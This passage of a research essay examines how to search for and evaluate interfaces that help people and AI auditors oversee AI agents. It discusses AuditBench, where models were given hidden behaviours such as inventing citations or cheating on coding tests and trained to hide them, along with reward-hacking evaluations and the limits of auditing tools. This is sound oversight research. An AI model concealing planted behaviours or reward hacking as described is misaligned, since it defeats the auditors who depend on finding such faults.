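|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| **12** | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| **100** | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Choosing among three designs with a perfect score works better on average than choosing among a hundred with a score that has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. The expert ratings of the ads had a correlation of about 0.24 with clicks, though 33 ads are too few for a precise estimate. A team whose score predicts quality poorly would therefore gain more from improving the score than from adding cells to its grid.

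For some tasks, oversight has a fairly good measure, the hit and false-alarm rates of people who check an agent's answers, but measuring these rates is expensive. The studies of browsing agents used twelve participant hours per design, so testing 33 displays at that rate would take 396 hours. At the $12 an hour that Dow's participants earned, that would cost about $4,750, some 24 times the cost of the ad campaign. A company that sells agents could afford this, but a proper test would need more people per display and cost several times more.

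The quick measures are worse. It takes a minute to ask people whether they like a display or feel confident using it, but their answers were a poor guide in the studies of neuron groups and chatbot traits. A search guided by such ratings could efficiently find the most reassuring display, even if it isn't the most useful one.

Speed is an exception because time is easy to record and is a valid measure when a person only has to look up a fact in a trace. Designers can predict pointing times and reading accuracy from a display's parts, but no comparable law exists for how a green tick changes someone's willingness to believe an answer.

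Advertisers can also keep measuring after an experiment ends, because every click leaves a record. But when a reviewer accepts a wrong answer in ordinary work, nothing on the screen shows the mistake, and often nobody finds out about it.

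## How could the space of oversight interfaces be searched?

The most direct search would test every design on people and keep the best one. The number of people this takes depends on how large a difference the search needs to detect. Suppose one group uses an old display and another uses a new one, and their average scores differ by d standard deviations. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

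people. The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test, which wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means it will detect a real difference of size d four times in five. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups.

In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the linked checklist had an effect size of 0.65 on the time people took to find errors and 0.18 on their accuracy. Detecting the first effect takes 38 people per group, and detecting the second takes 485. Testing all 220 possible designs in the grid for model internals with 485 people per design would take about 107,000 people.

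Paying 107,000 participants $12 each for an hour's work would come to about $1.3 million, which a large AI company could afford. But nobody could recruit that many professional auditors, and the results would cover only one task and one AI system. Also, even if all 220 designs were no better than the old display, five or six would look significantly better by chance.

### Testing choices instead of designs

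A factorial experiment varies several choices at once and gives each person a random combination. Seven yes-or-no choices for a display of an agent's work, such as whether it lists assumptions, shows warnings, or asks for the person's own estimate first, make 2⁷ = 128 designs. With 970 people, only seven or eight see each design, far too few to judge it. But 485 people see warnings and 485 don't, and the other six choices are balanced between the two groups. The experiment can therefore estimate the average effect of warnings about as precisely as a trial of warnings alone. The same people provide an equally good estimate for each of the other six choices, whereas seven separate trials of that size would take 6,790 people.

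This works well if each part helps by a similar amount whatever surrounds it. Suppose instead that a warning helps only when it links to the evidence behind it. These invented scores are in standard deviations above the old display:

| | No link to evidence | Link to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 0 | 0 |
| **Warning** | 0 | 0.18 |

Someone who tested each part alone would discard both. The factorial experiment would do a little better, because each part's average effect in it would be 0.09, but with 970 people it has only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect that small.

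The experiment can also estimate the interaction directly, using the same difference between differences as for Vipera's tree and suggestions, which here is 0.18. This estimate combines four group averages, each from a quarter of the people, so its margin of error is twice that of an average effect. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, or 3,880. That would be enough to test all 21 pairs of the seven choices, though about one in twenty pairs with no interaction would still appear to have one. Detecting a benefit of 0.18 that appeared only when three parts were present together would take sixteen times the original number, about 15,500.

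Enumerating every design has the greatest advantage over testing parts one by one when parts work only together, but these combined effects also take the most participants to detect.

### Transparency and a warning

Experiments on apartment prices show an interaction in practice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people for four experiments and published their hypotheses beforehand. Participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied.

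The first experiment tested every combination of two choices, whether the model used two or eight facts about each apartment and whether participants saw its formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. People who saw this formula were best at predicting the model's answers. They said they were more confident in the model than people who were shown the eight-fact model without its formula, but they followed its predictions no more closely.

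One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this odd layout and priced the apartment far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they were shown the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference.

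Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Their fourth experiment therefore crossed the formula with a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The 800 participants judged two such apartments. The published test statistics imply the following effects, which measure how much less people corrected the model when they could see its formula, in standard deviations:

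| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger apartment (726 square feet)** | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| **Smaller apartment (350 square feet)** | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Without the message, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model. With the message, neither apartment showed a significant effect. That doesn't quite establish an interaction, which requires comparing the two columns. The drop of 0.37 for the larger apartment is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01), but the drop of 0.19 for the smaller one could be (p ≈ 0.18). This uncertainty is expected, because an experiment with 800 people has 80% power to detect an average effect of 0.20, but an interaction has to be about 0.40 to be detected with the same power.

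A team that tested the formula without the message would have hidden the formula, but might have kept it after testing the two together. The test also favored the message, which never raised a false alarm because it appeared only on the two apartments that the researchers had chosen because the model would misjudge them. A real tool would have to detect unusual cases by itself, perhaps with a second model, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest.

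### Rules and rounds

Testing designs with people takes the most resources, so a search should remove as many designs as possible first. Rules are the easiest filter to apply. A consistency check can remove impossible designs, and weighted constraints like Draco's can rank the others. But even if rules removed nine-tenths of the 220 designs, testing the remaining 22 with 485 people each would take 10,670 people. Rules can also remove good designs, as the consistency check did when it ruled out steering a model's parameters.

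Testing in stages saves more participants. Suppose a team tests 16 designs on 30 people each and keeps the best four, then tests those on 120 people each and keeps the best one. It then compares the winner with the old display, using 485 new people for each. This takes 480 + 480 + 970 = 1,930 people, compared with 7,760 for testing all 16 designs on 485 people each. The last round needs new people because luck probably raised the winner's scores in the earlier rounds.

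Staged testing can eliminate the best design early. If one design is better than 15 equal rivals by 0.65, it will almost certainly survive the first round. If it is better by only 0.18, it will survive about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Staged testing therefore finds large improvements reliably but often misses small ones, which may be acceptable if small improvements aren't worth much.

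### Simulated users

A language model can also simulate a participant. This has had some success with ordinary interfaces. *AgentA/B* (2025) compared 1,000 simulated users with two million people in an online experiment. The simulated users explored less than people do, but they responded to a new filter design in the same direction.

Language models that correctly predict the direction of a design's effect on people are useful for rejecting bad designs. They are less useful for choosing among several designs that all seem to help, because that choice depends on the size of each effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used language models to repeat a study in which people judged news headlines with or without an AI's verdict on their credibility. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, but others exaggerated or distorted the size of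 the effects.

False positives may be a bigger problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments. Simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures came from the same model, it would produce an effect about as often whether or not people had shown one, so its sensitivity (d′) would be about zero. The true sensitivity is probably higher, because some of the human studies may have missed real effects.

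*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that two simulated users with identical descriptions can drift into different people when they encounter different versions of a system. A "40-year-old accountant" who sees a display full of warnings might become more careful than one who sees a plain log. Comparing the displays would then partly mean comparing two different people. Describing the users more fully at the start reduces the drift.

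Simulated users may also lack the human weaknesses that matter most in oversight. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found a large difference between the two groups, partly because real people settled for text that was good enough. A simulated overseer that reads every line of a trace would make a long trace look like a good design, even though real overseers might not read it all.

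Hullman and colleagues think simulations are suitable for deciding which designs to test on people but can't confirm an effect by themselves. For confirmation, they favour statistical calibration, which uses a smaller sample of real people to correct the bias in a larger simulated sample. This can reduce the number of people a study needs, though the size of the reduction depends on how well the model predicts their responses. Simulations also have a more modest use in rehearsing a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that creates 50 simulated participants so that researchers can revise an experiment before real people take part.

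Automated search is already practical when the intended reader is a language model. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to invent statistical models along with the text that describes each one. GPT-4o then read only the text and answered questions about the model, such as what it would predict for a given case. Nine runs produced 467 designs. One was nearly as accurate as the most accurate existing model and passed 71% of the reading tests, compared with 17% for that model. The search had not used these tests, so the design had not been tuned to pass them. This is much closer to a systematic search than anything in the user studies, and an automatic score made it possible. However, the score measures only whether GPT-4o can use the text, and a person might find the same text hard to follow.

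### AI auditors with different tools

Because an AI auditor does the inspecting itself, tools can be compared by whether they help it find a known fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in language models, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

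The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in all but one of the 13 set-ups it also had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With 16 audits for each model and set-up, the comparison took 11,648 audits. People could not have done this, because someone who has learned a model's hidden behaviour can't audit it again, whereas an AI auditor starts each run with no memory of earlier ones.

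Three of the tools let the auditor get text from a model in unusual ways, by choosing the first words of the model's reply, having the model write the user's message, or having it continue raw text. Each of these tools also had a version in which a second language model wrote a batch of up to 100 varied inputs and returned all the results together.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
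| The three text tools, with the auditor writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| The three text tools, with batches of inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Both versions of the text tools gave the same access to the model, so the gain came from how the tools were packaged. This is encouraging for interface design, because changing how an auditor uses a tool mattered more than most of the differences between tools.

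Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools in isolation, by having a language model that knew the hidden behaviour check whether a tool's output contained evidence of it. A tool could do well on this test and still fail to help the auditor. Sometimes the auditor never tried the tool, as happened with the simple text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Sometimes the tool distracted the auditor. Auditors who read the summaries of earlier tests questioned the model about a third as often as auditors without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. And sometimes the auditor saw the evidence but couldn't interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of such problems, but the auditor responded with general questions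 about puzzles and coding.

A search that ranked tools by their output in isolation would choose some of the wrong ones. Isolated tests are still worth running because they require few resources, and Sheshadri and colleagues used them to improve their tools before the full audits. These tests are better for rejecting tools whose output contains no evidence than for choosing among the rest.

The comparison has two limitations as a model for a search. Every model had a fault and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the score does not measure false accusations. The auditor also had only one extra tool at a time, so the comparison does not measure interactions between tools. Giving each audit a random selection of the 12 tools would turn the same number of runs into a factorial experiment, and interactions are much more practical to measure when the participants are programs.

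### How far to trust an automated audit

The ranking of tools depends on how the researchers planted the fault. The batch version of text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Against the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each method. The success of tools that read the models' internals still varied a great deal between methods.

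Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues' tools for reading activations did not help with everyday mistakes. They point out that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural mistake usually comes from something that belongs in the conversation, such as a misleading name in a piece of code.

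*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) showed that the background material an AI auditor receives can change the result. The study used Petri, a program in which one model invents a scenario to test another and a panel of models scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. For reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, giving the auditor an unrelated codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Giving it records of the tested model's earlier behaviour raised the score for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

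The auditor had received both those records and the abstract of the paper behind the earlier test. The abstract alone produced most of the increase, so most of it probably didn't come from learning the model's habits from the records. The increase disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently. Neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

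A new display usually comes with new instructions, which can distort comparisons between interfaces. If the instructions for one display happen to mention the type of fault, that display may perform better for this reason alone. Slater and colleagues recommend careful piloting and suggest trying several auditor models. A search could also shuffle the instructions independently of the displays.

Even a reliable ranking for AI auditors might not hold for people. An AI auditor doesn't get bored in week ten, and it can read 100 replies in seconds, so the batch tools that helped it most might overwhelm a person. Much of the variation between the displays for the aquarium task is in layout, and a clear layout doesn't help an auditor that receives its evidence as text. People may also have advantages, since someone who knows the subject might have recognised the programming clue that the AI auditor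 missed. Haiku 4.5 is also far from the strongest model available, so some of its difficulty in choosing tools may disappear with better auditors.

Researchers could check how well results from AI auditors or simulated users transfer to people by taking ten displays already tested on people and seeing whether the auditors or simulated users rank them in the same order as the human results do. The human results should be unpublished, because a language model may have been trained on published ones.

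### A fair test of enumeration

All these methods compare designs, so they can't be used to test whether enumeration works better than ad hoc design. That would require comparing teams of designers who use each approach, and nobody appears to have done this for oversight tools.

Such a test could give every team the same job, for example building a display that helps people check a browsing agent's answers, and randomly assign each team one of three methods. Enumeration teams would list dimensions, cross them into a grid, remove the impossible designs and search the rest. Ad hoc teams would build whatever seemed best. A third group would sketch three different displays, without a grid, before getting feedback on any of them. This group is needed because the experiments on advertisements and ball launchers already favour considering several ideas. If enumeration beat ad hoc design but only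 tied with three sketches, the grid itself would have added little.

Every team would get the same number of working hours, the same software components and code-writing model, and the same allowance for testing, perhaps 100 participant hours. Time spent listing dimensions would count toward the working hours. A team could use its testing allowance to screen many designs or to improve one.

A separate group would prepare the faults and keep the final set hidden from the teams. The set should include natural errors, errors planted in several ways, and enough correct answers that teams gain nothing by suspecting everything. The planted faults should also be checked to confirm that they appear. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened models from AuditBench and kept only seven whose behaviour was clear enough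 for their purposes. Tests of tools that explain a model's behaviour could use Karvonen and colleagues' method for finding natural mistakes and testing their causes, which costs only a dollar or two per investigation.

The people who judge the final displays should be new to the study, and each should use only one display. The organisers would publish the scoring rule before any team starts, because anyone free to choose the score afterwards could choose the result. The linked checklist, for example, would have won on speed and lost on confidence. A reasonable main score is sensitivity, d′, under a fixed time limit. The organisers would also report the time taken and how confident people were in their wrong verdicts. The final should include the old display too, in case none of the three methods improves on it.

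The number of teams limits what this test can show. If thousands of people judge one team's display, the test measures that display precisely but provides little evidence about the method, because the team may just have been talented. The formula from the start of this section applies with teams in place of people. With 20 teams per method, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two methods, where the standard deviation measures how much displays from different teams vary. Detecting a difference of 0.65 would take 38 teams per method. Sixty teams with 50 judges each would need 3,000 judges, fewer than took part in the apartment experiments, but finding 60 comparable teams of designers would be hard. Students could fill many of the places, but the results would then be less informative about professionals.

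Before starting, each team should also write down the display it would build if it had to choose right away. If the enumeration teams won but had mostly built their first ideas, it would be hard to credit the grid. The case for enumeration would be much stronger if their best displays came from cells that no team had thought of beforehand.
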